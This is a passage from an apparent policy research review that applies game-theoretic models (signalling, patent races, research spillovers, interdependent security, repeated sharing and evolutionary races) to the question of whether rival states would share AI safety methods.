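| Enmity | Sender's position | Payoff if it stays silent | Payoff if it offers help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Far ahead | 0.66 | 0.75 |
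| 0.5 | Level | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Far ahead | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 | Level | 0.10 | 0.08 |

At enmity 0.5, a sender that is level with its rival and one that is far ahead both gain by looking strong, so a level sender is tempted to bluff. If level senders always made the offer too, the rival would learn nothing from it about the sender's strength. For only the sender that is far ahead to make the offer, giving up the method would have to lower a level sender's payoff by more than 0.13 and the stronger sender's by less than 0.16.

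The helper's loss does not always follow that pattern. In the earlier race with a perfectly decisive outcome and enmity at 0.5, giving the laggard a method that cut its cost of safety from 1 to 0.75 did not lower the leader's payoff if the lead was at least 0.625. It lowered the leader's payoff by 0.2 at a lead of 0.5, but by 0.02 at a lead of 0.05. A state that gives its method away could therefore be very far ahead or barely ahead. It could even be behind, since a state trailing by 0.2 doubled its payoff in that race by giving its method to the leader. The receiver needs other evidence to tell these cases apart.

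A bluff can also fail because the receiver doesn't react as the sender expected. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that their missile boasts would make the United States accept their demands, but the boasts led to an American build-up instead. Unlike a boast, safety help has to work, and the receiver can check whether it does. But a working safety test shows only that the sender can write such tests, not that it has the system they were written for.

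At enmity 1, both kinds of sender do better by staying silent. A state far ahead of a hostile rival may therefore withhold help it could easily give, so that the rival keeps believing the race is close. A state that does not know how hostile its rival is takes a risk whether it offers help or stays silent. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that uncertainty about an audience's preferences can be a reason to disclose nothing.

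Research on hidden arming suggests that states have another reason for secrecy. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon argues that states have private information about their capabilities and an incentive to misrepresent it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Andrew Kydd found in 2000 that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private to get better terms in later bargaining. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Meirowitz and Sartori model two states that start with no secrets and can invest in military capacity before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. By this reasoning, a state might withhold a safety method because sharing it would reveal something about its arsenal, even if it would like its rival's systems to be safer.

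Even a hint of a hidden weapons program can be dangerous. In Debs and Monteiro (2013), *Known Unknowns*, peace prevails if an adversary can see all of a state's military investments, because the threat of attack deters the state from investments that would shift the balance of power. If the state can hide investments, the adversary may attack without conclusive evidence. Sharing a test for a weapon that nobody knew the sender was building might strengthen an adversary's suspicions without settling them.

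An offer is also weak evidence of what the sender would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk costs, which are sacrifices a state bears whatever it does later, work badly as signals. An aggressive state would make the same sacrifices as a restrained one, because it gains even more from preventing an attack on itself while it is still building its advantage. Patell and Guest do not discuss safety help, but giving a rival a method that cannot be taken back is a sunk cost of this kind.

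### What patent races add

The closest model to a safety offer comes from economists' work on patent races. In Gill (2004), *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, the leading firm has finished the first stage of a project and must decide whether to continue and whether to publish its result. Publishing can help a follower with a worse result close part of the gap, but it also shows that the leader intends to continue, which may persuade the follower to quit.

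Suppose results run from 0 to 1, finishing the project costs 0.6, and having a competitor reduces each firm's revenue by a tenth. Under Gill's formulas, the follower continues with a result of at least 0.2 if the leader has dropped out, but needs at least 0.33 if the leader continues. A follower with a result of 0.3 therefore quits once it is sure the leader is still in the race, unless the published result raises the follower's own result to at least 0.33.

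Gill finds that the strongest leaders stay silent when competition is weak, costs are moderate and publication helps the follower enough. A leader with a poor result drops out and publishes nothing. One with a fairly good result continues and publishes, while one with a very good result continues in secret because publishing would help the follower too much. Silence can then mean either failure or a large lead. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader never publishes, and the follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing. A state that takes a rival's silence as a sign of weakness could therefore be badly wrong.

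Even partial help can reveal the sender's full capability. In Anton and Yao (2003), *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, an inventor decides how much of a cheaper production method to disclose, knowing that a court may later let a competitor use it. In equilibrium, the inventor discloses a method whose cost is halfway between its own cost and the highest possible cost. If the highest cost is 10 and the inventor's is 4, it discloses how to produce at 7. The competitor learns only that method but can work out that the inventor's cost is 4. A state that shared half of its testing methods might likewise reveal the strength of its whole program, if its rival understood how it chose what to share.

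That result holds when appearing strong makes the competitor produce less. If the firms compete on price instead, appearing strong does not make the competitor less aggressive. Anton and Yao find that every inventor then discloses as little as possible. This resembles the race at enmity 1, where neither kind of sender wants to appear far ahead.

How much a sender discloses also depends on the size of the advance. In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) find that when legal protection is weak, firms fully disclose small inventions and mostly keep large ones secret. States have even less protection, because no court can stop a rival's military from using what it has learned. A state that freely shares minor tests may therefore be holding back more important ones.

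Patent law also rewards disclosure, but a rival state has no comparable way to do so. Scotchmer and Green (1990), in *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law*, show that how much technical information firms disclose depends on how new an invention must be to earn a patent. A state offering safety help gets no such reward, so its benefit has to come from the rival's response or from the lower risk of disaster. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs. If this carries over to states, offers should be rarest in races where the winner gains the most.

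### Sending something general

A sender can reveal less by choosing less specific help. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider shared protocols one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. A protocol can set out practices both sides already know, so neither has to expose anything sensitive. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents by default, decide case by case on detailed evaluation methods, and normally withhold test results for unreleased systems.

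General help also tends to be less useful. A standard that calls for testing agents under realistic conditions reveals almost nothing about the sender, but it may not make safety much easier for the rival either. A detailed set of simulated battles could save the rival months of work, but it would show which weapons and situations the sender has in mind.

A state could also make sharing routine, for instance by publishing every test of a certain kind whether it is ahead or behind. The receiver would then learn nothing about the state's lead from an offer, and in the example would still put the chance that the sender is far ahead at 50 percent. The rule would have to cover methods the state would rather keep secret, because a rival that noticed an exception would have reason to ask what the missing test was for.

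## Free-riding when safety knowledge spills over

A state that receives safety methods from a rival has less reason to develop its own. If the recipient's findings flow back, the sender can cut its research too. Economists call relying on work that someone else does free-riding. How much each side can free-ride depends on the spillover, β (beta), which is the share of one side's safety research that also benefits the other. It ranges from 0, where each side can use only its own findings, to 1, where everything one side learns is equally useful to both.

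Spillover applies to safety knowledge but not to the effort that goes into a particular system. A rival can copy a method for testing whether battle-management agents can recognise a military exercise. But running the test on one set of agents, fixing their faults and making them wait for human approval makes only those agents safer. In the equation k = x − cs, better knowledge lowers c, the performance lost per unit of safety, s. A side must still give up cs in performance, however good its rival's research is.

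### Research that replaces research

Suppose each side values its usable safety knowledge at

B × ln(1 + own research + β × rival's research)

and pays p for each unit of research it does. Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of knowledge worth less than the one before. B measures how much the side values safety knowledge. A side stops when one more unit of research is worth only what it costs, which happens when its usable knowledge reaches B/p − 1. If B/p is 3 for both sides, each stops at 2.

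| Spillover (β) | Each side's research | Each side's usable knowledge | Research if they decide jointly | Usable knowledge if they decide jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.33 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

Full spillover halves what each side spends on research but adds nothing to what either side knows. Both sides are better off because they can spend the savings elsewhere. Their systems become safer only if they spend the savings on safety effort, and the race may become more dangerous if they spend them on performance.

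This result holds whenever a unit of knowledge is equally useful whoever produced it, each unit of research costs the same, and both sides still do some research. It does not depend on the logarithm. The last two columns show what the sides lose by deciding separately. Each ignores the benefit of its research to the other, so at full spillover they stop at 2 units of usable knowledge, although 5 would be best for them jointly.

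Suppose β is 0.5 and research becomes a quarter cheaper for one side, which raises its B/p from 3 to 4. That side now wants 3 units of usable knowledge, so it doubles its research from 1.33 to 2.67. Half of this reaches the other side, which halves its own research and its research bill, going from 1.33 to 0.67, and has the same 2 units of usable knowledge as before. A state that pays to make its rival's research cheaper may therefore end up free-riding on that research.

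Free-riding ends when a side has no research left to cut. If the helped side's B/p rises to 5, it does 4 units of research and the other side does none. If B/p rises to 7, the helped side does 6 units and the other side can use 3 of them, which is more than it would have done on its own.

Making research cheaper can raise a rival's safety knowledge when a gift of finished knowledge would not. Suppose a rival has a B/p of 3 and cannot use anyone else's research, so it does 2 units of its own. If a state gives it 1 unit of finished knowledge, the rival cuts its own research to 1 unit and still has 2 units of knowledge. If the state instead provides a simulator that makes research a quarter cheaper, the rival's knowledge rises to 3 units.

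Finished knowledge helps more when the side receiving it would have done little research itself. A side with a B/p of 1.5 would stop at 0.5 units on its own. If its rival does 2 units and β is 0.5, it does no research but has 1 unit to use, twice what it would have had alone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says that exchanging safety methods helps AI companies avoid redundant work and raises the minimum level of safety across the industry. In this example, two equal sides would get only the first benefit, because the minimum rises only if one side would otherwise have known less than the other.

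### Competitors that learn from each other

The example so far ignores that a rival's research may make that rival a stronger competitor. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d’Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) includes this effect. In its model, two firms choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by 1 and its rival's by β. A rival's research changes a firm's output in proportion to 2β − 1. The firm produces more if β is above 0.5, because its savings from the rival's research outweigh the effect of stronger competition, and less if β is below 0.5.

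The next table applies their formulas to an example. The price starts at 20 and falls by 1 for each unit sold, production costs 10 per unit before any research, and x units of research cost x². Usable knowledge is a firm's own research plus β times its rival's.

| Spillover (β) | Research if firms decide separately | Usable knowledge | Research if firms decide jointly | Usable knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
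| 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Going from no spillover to full spillover halves the firms' research when they decide separately, but more than triples it when they choose research jointly and still compete for customers. At low spillover, firms do less research when they decide jointly than when they decide separately, because much of what one firm gains from research comes at the other's expense. Two states that exchanged all their safety findings but set their research budgets separately would be like the firms that decide separately under full spillover, which do 1.43 units of research. To get the larger benefit, the states would also have to agree on how much research each would do.

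Spillover can increase usable knowledge even if it causes some free-riding. In this model, when the firms decide separately, usable knowledge is highest at β = 0.5. Each additional unit of research costs a firm more than the last, so two firms can produce more by dividing the work, and moderate spillover lets them do this. As spillover rises from zero, dividing the work at first adds more knowledge than free-riding removes. The earlier example had no such gain because every unit of research cost the same.

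In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that spillovers are larger for general research than for applied development. General principles for testing AI agents would therefore spread more easily than a test for one weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that rivals have a common interest in sharing safety advances that give little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But a side also has less reason to fund an advance that gives it no edge. Rivals may therefore be most tempted to free-ride on the research they can most easily share.

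The threshold of 0.5 probably does not apply to states. The two firms face no common disaster, but a state can benefit from its rival's safety research even if it cannot use any of the findings, because that research may make the rival's agents less likely to start a war by mistake.

### When the loser's precautions also count

A side can also free-ride on safety effort, even though it cannot copy it, if its rival's precautions help to protect both sides. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, the chance of avoiding a disaster is

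γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

where γ (gamma) is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1, only the winner's precautions matter, as in the basic model, and at γ = 0.5, both sides' precautions matter equally.

When neither side knows any capability, their formula multiplies the basic model's safety level, before the cap at 1, by 1 − η(1 − γ), because a side now benefits less from its own extra precautions. If the side wins, each extra unit of its safety raises the chance of avoiding a disaster by γ instead of 1. If it loses, the extra unit raises that chance by 1 − γ, but a safe victory for the rival is worth only 1 − η to the side. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the expected benefit of taking precautions falls by a fraction η(1 − γ). Those precautions still reduce the side's chance of winning by as much as before.

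Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so each person tends to pay too little. In the race, each side's precautions lower its own chance of winning, but part of their benefit is to make a rival's victory safer.

This table applies the formula to a perfectly decisive race with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9.

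| Winner's share (γ) | Each side's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 56% |

When enmity is 0.5 and μ is the same, both sides remain fully safe at every γ in the table. The public-good effect still weakens their incentive to be safe, but not enough to make them cut safety. When enmity is 0, the effect disappears because each side values a rival's safe win as much as its own.

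The disaster risk also rises with the loser's share when the sides know their capabilities. This happens at m = 5 and m = 10 in the published simulations of races where both capabilities are public. A selection effect adds to the risk because the loser is usually the less capable side and has often cut safety further to try to win. The race therefore becomes riskier when the loser's choices count for more.

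Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by the economist Todd Sandler as a parallel from climate policy. Countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, and the explanation given is that a country keeps a larger share of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

### When one side's safety encourages the other's

A rival's precautions can also make a side more careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies airlines that decide whether to screen bags for bombs. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

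In their numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags. It also has a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. The loss is 1,000 and screening costs 185. These are the airline's expected costs:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

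Each airline prefers to screen only if the other does. Screening is worth less to an airline when the other does not screen, because a bomb transferred from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway. The model therefore has two equilibria, one in which both screen and one in which neither does, even though each would save 95 if both screened.

Suppose neither airline screens and a subsidy lowers one airline's cost of screening from 185 to 175. That airline now screens whatever the other does, since even if the other doesn't screen, its expected total cost is 275 with screening and 280 without. The other airline then prefers to screen too, even at the full price. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) call this kind of change tipping in *You Only Die Once*, and show that persuading one airline or a small group is sometimes enough to change what all the others do.

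Two states might be in a similar position if their battle-management agents operated in the same waters and either state's agents could start a war by mistake. A state would gain less from making its own agents safer while its rival's remained dangerous. If it helped make the rival's agents safe, it could then find it worthwhile to improve its own. The airlines are not racing each other, however, so the example leaves out the possibility that a rival that gives up less performance for safety could use the difference to get ahead.

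Tipping also becomes harder as the number of careless participants grows. Kunreuther and Heal show this with a computer network in which one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and loss, protecting a computer is worth up to 180 if one other computer is unprotected, but only 77 if nine others are and about 1 if 49 are. If many states fielded dangerous agents, helping one of them might therefore do little to encourage the rest to invest in safety.

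A person has less reason to get vaccinated if everyone else already is. Heal and Kunreuther find that research works the same way. Suppose a safety project costs 40, has a 50 percent chance of success, and would give both sides a method worth 100 to each. If only one side tries, the project is worth 50 to that side. If both try, each project matters only if the other fails, so it is worth only 25 to the side running it, less than it costs. In equilibrium, one side does the research and the other waits. A second project would be worth 50 to the two sides together, more than its cost, but neither side would pay for it alone.

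An advantage to being first can solve this problem. If the first side to succeed gets 150 instead of 100, the second project is worth 50 to the side that runs it under the paper's formula, so both sides invest. A state might value being first with a safety method because it could then field safe agents before its rival, but this would also give it a reason to keep the method secret.

Whether one side's safety contribution encourages or discourages the other's therefore depends on how the two combine. The last two columns of the next table show how much the combined level rises when one side raises its contribution from 0.5 to 0.6.

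| How the contributions combine | Rival at 0.2 | Rival at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The lower one decides | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both must succeed, so they multiply | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| They count equally in an average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The higher one decides | 0.10 | 0 |

When the lower of two safety contributions determines the outcome, the sides face what economists call a weakest-link problem. A side gains nothing by being safer than its rival but has a reason to catch up with a safer one. Deployed weapons are close to this case if the least safe system is most likely to cause a disaster. In a best-shot problem, the higher contribution determines the outcome, so a side can leave the work to its rival. A safety method that both sides can use as soon as either finds it comes close to this. The same two states may therefore free-ride on each other's research while testing by one gives the other a reason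 to test its own systems.

People may also match a rival's caution for other reasons. The players who copied their rivals in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han did not face a weakest-link problem, because one player's setback did not harm the other. Competition or reciprocity might explain their choices.

### Who pays for safety research

Recent work on AI companies mostly predicts that they will do too little safety research, for several reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to one of them, which is that some harms fall on people outside the company. A company can ignore part of such a harm even if no competitor uses its research, so preventing spillovers would not solve this problem.

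*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) instead argues that spillovers and large upfront costs probably lead companies to do too little exploratory safety research, and it considers compulsory insurance as a remedy. If AI companies had to buy cover from a jointly owned insurer, they would in effect all be paying into a joint research programme for what the paper calls "essentially a public good". Rival militaries have no common insurer, so they would need another way to share the cost of research.

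In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of its investment, while the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Competition can therefore increase safety work, at least in a market where firms profit from it. A state that gives its rival a safety method is more like the provider, because it pays for research that partly benefits others.

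Two models of the pace of AI development leave out free-riding on safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. If the firms had to fund that progress themselves, each might leave the work to the other, and the threshold would rise more slowly. In the main version of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every lab puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety, so no lab can cut its safety work when another does more.

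That second paper does study spillover of capability knowledge. If all three labs immediately published every capability finding, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the others' systems, so a lab would weigh the whole added danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. In the main scenario, the share of computing power that labs use for capability research would fall from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the same as under a common rule. The race would then be much safer, whereas spillover of safety research can leave the sides no safer than before.

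Publication would have a weaker effect in practice than in the model. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and keeping some research private can give it a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would be able to read published findings. If two states shared capability research, the one behind could gain stronger weapons long before either side lost hope of getting ahead.

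## Reciprocal and conditional sharing in repeated races

In the free-riding examples, neither side made its research or help conditional on what the other did. Two states that expect to deal with each other for years can do this. Each can share a safety method this year and share the next one only if the other reciprocates.

### What repetition adds

Suppose that every year, each of two states develops a new way to test battle-management agents and decides whether to share it with the other. Receiving a method raises a state's payoff by 5. Sharing one lowers its payoff by 2, because the rival becomes more competitive. If both share, each gains 3, and if neither shares, both get 0. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gains 5.

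In a single year, each state does better by withholding its method, whatever the other does, so neither shares and both miss a gain of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, uses the same structure for a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state. Both states would benefit if both accepted limits, but the minister's worst outcome is to accept them while the rival quietly speeds up.

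If the exchange repeats every year, each state can follow a rule called a grim trigger: share until the other withholds, then never share again. Let f be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with the same payoff this year. Against a rival that follows the rule, always sharing is worth 3 + 3f + 3f² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − f). Withholding brings 5 this year and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if f is 0.4 or more. In general, the condition is

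f ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff from withholding while the rival shares, R is the payoff when both share, and P is the payoff when neither does. A state that values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's easily meets the condition here. If giving a method away cost 4 instead of 2, f would have to be at least 0.8.

Repetition makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to withhold, neither gains by sharing alone, so never sharing is also an equilibrium. A known end date rules out sharing. If both states know that year ten is the last, neither has a reason to share in year ten. Withholding in year nine then brings no later penalty, so neither shares in year nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

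A state's threat to stop sharing safety methods must also be credible, but carrying it out may make the rival's systems more dangerous to both states. Stafford and Trager point out that organisations whose main aim is a safer race have a similar problem, because they cannot convincingly threaten to race unsafely.

A trailing state can gain by making the leader safer, so it may help even if it gets nothing in return. A leader usually loses by helping a trailing state, so it has more reason to want something in exchange.

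### When a decisive win can end the race

A state that has won decisively no longer needs its rival's help, and the loser may be unable to punish it. The chance of such a win weakens the threat of later punishment, because the race may end before the rival can carry it out and because a small advantage this year might decide the race.

Suppose the race can end at the close of any year, and winning is worth 100 more than losing. Two states that both share each have an even chance of winning. A state that withholds its method has a 60 percent chance of winning if the race ends that year, but no advantage in later years. The other payoffs are as before, and f is 0.95 for a race that is sure to continue.

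| Yearly chance that the race ends | Gain from withholding once | Value of the later sharing it loses | Does sharing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 57 | Yes |
| 10% | 3 | 17.7 | Yes |
| 30% | 5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 40% | 6 | 4.0 | No |

Sharing breaks down once the yearly chance that the race ends passes about 33 percent. If a higher chance of ending only shortened the future, sharing would last until that chance reached about 58 percent. If withholding raised the chance of winning to 80 percent instead of 60, the 33 percent limit would fall to about 22 percent.

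Two states might therefore exchange safety methods for years while the end of the race is far off, then stop as it gets close, when their systems are most dangerous. If a race is almost certain to end in its first period, as in the earlier example where both states deployed at their limits, a threat to withhold methods later has no effect.

### A bargain between leader and laggard

Stafford and Trager study a different exchange, in which the leader shares older knowledge and the laggard stops pursuing the decisive technology. In their model, two states collect knowledge one unit at a time. Each period that a state does research reduces its payoff by 1 and gives it a fixed chance of discovering another unit. The research also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.

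One of these discoveries is a decisive technology, which the paper calls transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one. The first state to reach it gains a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss. A state also gets the full benefit of any unit of ordinary knowledge that only it has, while the two states split the benefit of a unit they both have.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final, decisive discovery. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, both states race from then on. The leader is certain to win as long as the bargain lasts, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and it has already tested what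 it shares.

In one of the paper's examples, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being decisive. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. The bargain works only if the leader is exactly 2 units ahead. The laggard defects if the gap is 1, and the leader defects if it is 3 or more. If losing is worth −1 instead, the bargain fails at every gap.

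The paper shows these results as charts. The numbers below come from solving the model with the same values. Each number is a state's gain over time from keeping the bargain, so a state with a negative number would break it.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain, losing costs 4 | Leader's gain, losing costs 4 | Laggard's gain, losing costs 1 | Leader's gain, losing costs 1 |
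|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | 7.8 | −1.8 |

The laggard compares its chance of winning with what it would save on research and accidents by giving up. At a gap of 1, its 35 percent chance of winning is worth more than the savings, but at a gap of 2 the savings are worth more.

At every gap, a unit of knowledge brings the leader 0.9 per period if it keeps the unit to itself and 0.45 if it shares, so withholding one unit gains it about 8.6 over time. The further ahead the leader is, the less dangerous the race that would follow withholding. When the penalty for losing is only 1, the danger is too small to make the leader share at any gap.

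A bigger prize therefore helps this bargain, although it made the yearly exchange of methods harder to sustain, because withholding methods there improved a state's chance of winning. Here the leader is certain to win if it keeps the bargain and might lose if it breaks it. A bigger prize also tempts the laggard to race, so the gap between the two cannot be too small.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary knowledge is moderately valuable. When it is less valuable, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, sometimes because the laggard gives up without receiving anything. When accidents are harmful enough, even a leader that is far ahead will share to stop the laggard from experimenting. If ordinary knowledge is valuable enough, both states race regardless of the gap. Stafford and Trager prove when a large gap is enough to prevent a race, but their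 conditions for the middle range rest partly on computation.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. But the leader would keep making discoveries while the laggard stood still, so the gap would grow. In the example above, the laggard's chance of winning a race would fall from 24 percent at a gap of 2 to 12 percent at a gap of 4. The leader would have less and less reason to pay and might eventually stop.

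A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the payments end, while it still has a chance. A leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

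Payments can be sustained in some cases, including some where sharing cannot. They break down most easily when discoveries come quickly but the decisive discovery is far off, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the gap will become too wide for payments to continue. If discoveries come slowly, even a leader close to stopping may keep paying for a long time, and the laggard may be content to wait.

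The same logic makes the bargain uncomfortable for a military. The bargain works only if the leader keeps its rival able to threaten it, and a new government might not accept that.

### When each side can hide what it does

In one extension of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard can experiment in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge, but it gains nothing from its own discoveries until it uses them openly, and an accident would expose it. Stafford and Trager find that for some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the laggard keeps its word even though the leader cannot check, because the decisive technology is too distant or accidents are too likely or too harmful.

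In another extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to share on a fixed schedule, and bad luck can end the bargain. Suppose the leader starts 2 units ahead, must hand over one unit every three periods, and has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period. There is a 1 percent chance that it discovers nothing for nine periods and has nothing left to give at the third handover. The laggard cannot tell an unlucky leader from a dishonest one, so it resumes the race. Even so, a scheduled bargain can last if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable and each has only a small chance of being decisive.

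Information about a rival is more useful in repeated races, because a state can punish a breach only if it learns of one. In the one-round models, by contrast, learning that a race was close led both sides to cut safety. The repeated-race model still assumes that both states agree on what counts as a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

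### From technology to safety methods

*The IAEA Solution* models technology sharing but not investment in safety. The shared knowledge may include ways to operate a system safely, but neither state chooses how much care to take. Stafford and Trager mention only in a note that a bargain keeping one side out of the race would also reduce the pressure to cut corners.

A safety method could serve as the leader's side of the bargain only if the laggard valued it enough to give up the decisive technology in return. In the earlier race with unequal costs, a laggard with an enmity of 1 took no precautions, so slightly cheaper safety was worth nothing to it. A leader would need to offer such a rival something else as well, perhaps civilian technology. A less hostile laggard would value the method more, but a bargain to restrain it would also be less necessary.

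A laggard that breaks the agreement also keeps every method it has already received and can use what it saves on safety to race. The leader loses less if this happens when it shares its methods in small steps.

### Strategies that compete in a population

Researchers have used a separate group of models to study which habits would spread if developers copied whoever was doing well. In the first of these models, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers meet in pairs and race over many rounds. As in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, they choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round, and Unsafe is faster but risks a setback. Safe development also costs something.

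Each developer in the model always plays Safe, always plays Unsafe, or follows a conditional strategy of playing Safe first and then copying the rival's last move. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of more successful developers, but they occasionally change strategy at random.

If Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way, the results divide at two levels of risk:

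- Below a 33 percent risk of a setback, developers do best as a group by taking the risk, and they take it.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would do better if all were safe, but Unsafe development spreads. This is the range in which safety needs outside support.
- Above 78 percent, Safe development spreads without support.

Both limits follow from the payoffs. Two Unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two Safe ones, so they gain more per round on average unless the risk is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. In a population that is half Safe and half Unsafe, a Safe developer gets half the prize against another Safe one and nothing against an Unsafe one, an average of a quarter. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe one and half against another Unsafe one, an average of three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safe development does better only if 0.25 exceeds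 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − risk), which requires a risk above 78 percent.

The conditional strategy does not change these limits in a short race. It loses half a step in the first round against a rival that always plays Unsafe, and copying the rival cannot win it back. In a very long race, where most of the gains come before the finish, it does better than always playing Safe if Unsafe developers are rarely caught. As in the yearly exchange of methods, reciprocity works only if the race lasts long enough and developers have something to gain before it ends.

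To explain their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. In their model, always playing Unsafe is the most common strategy when the maximum setback risk is 10 percent. The new strategy is most common at 60 percent, and the one that opens with Safe is most common at 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of AI models playing the same game, uses this sequence as a benchmark.

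In the experiment, two players who open with Safe and then copy each other can expect 59 points each. If one of them instead opens with Unsafe and then copies, that player can expect about 62 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 47 when it is 90 percent. A promise to reciprocate is therefore not enough to discourage an unsafe first move when the maximum risk is 60 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races in which some developers have many more competitors than others. Unsafe development is less common in these races, and there is less need for regulation. This result has little bearing on a race between two states.

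### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can make a binding safety promise beforehand. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If one developer breaks it, the other or an outside institution can slow that developer down. Developers that never promised face no penalty.

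Under the strategy closest to conditional sharing, a developer promises to be safe, keeps the promise if the other side also commits, and punishes the other side for cheating. If the other side refuses to commit, the developer plays Unsafe. This strategy is the most common in the lower part of the range of risks where safety needs support. At higher risks, developers that are always safe and make no promise become the most common. At low risks, most developers refuse to commit and openly play Unsafe.

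How well this works depends on how much speed the punisher gives up. In the favourable case, it gives up 0.3 of its own speed to slow the cheat by 1. In the unfavourable case, it gives up as much speed as it takes away, and some developers that promise safety and then break their word survive. Others keep their promises but leave the punishing to someone else, which is another kind of free-riding. A state would need some hold over its rival, such as control over the supply of advanced chips, to impose such a penalty without slowing itself much.

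### Can two states evolve?

Evolutionary models of a population are a poor fit for two governments, which do not meet a stream of opponents and may have no safer state left to copy after a catastrophe. Stafford and Trager object that these models leave out strategic choice and assume that something like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. In their own model, every new technology carries some risk, and a failure also harms the other side.

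Defenders can answer part of this objection. Han and colleagues report that the limits stay the same when a setback harms both sides. Fernández Domingos and Han also find the same order when they look for equilibria among their four strategies without copying or selection. Always playing Unsafe and opening with Unsafe are equilibria at low and intermediate risk, and opening with Safe is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

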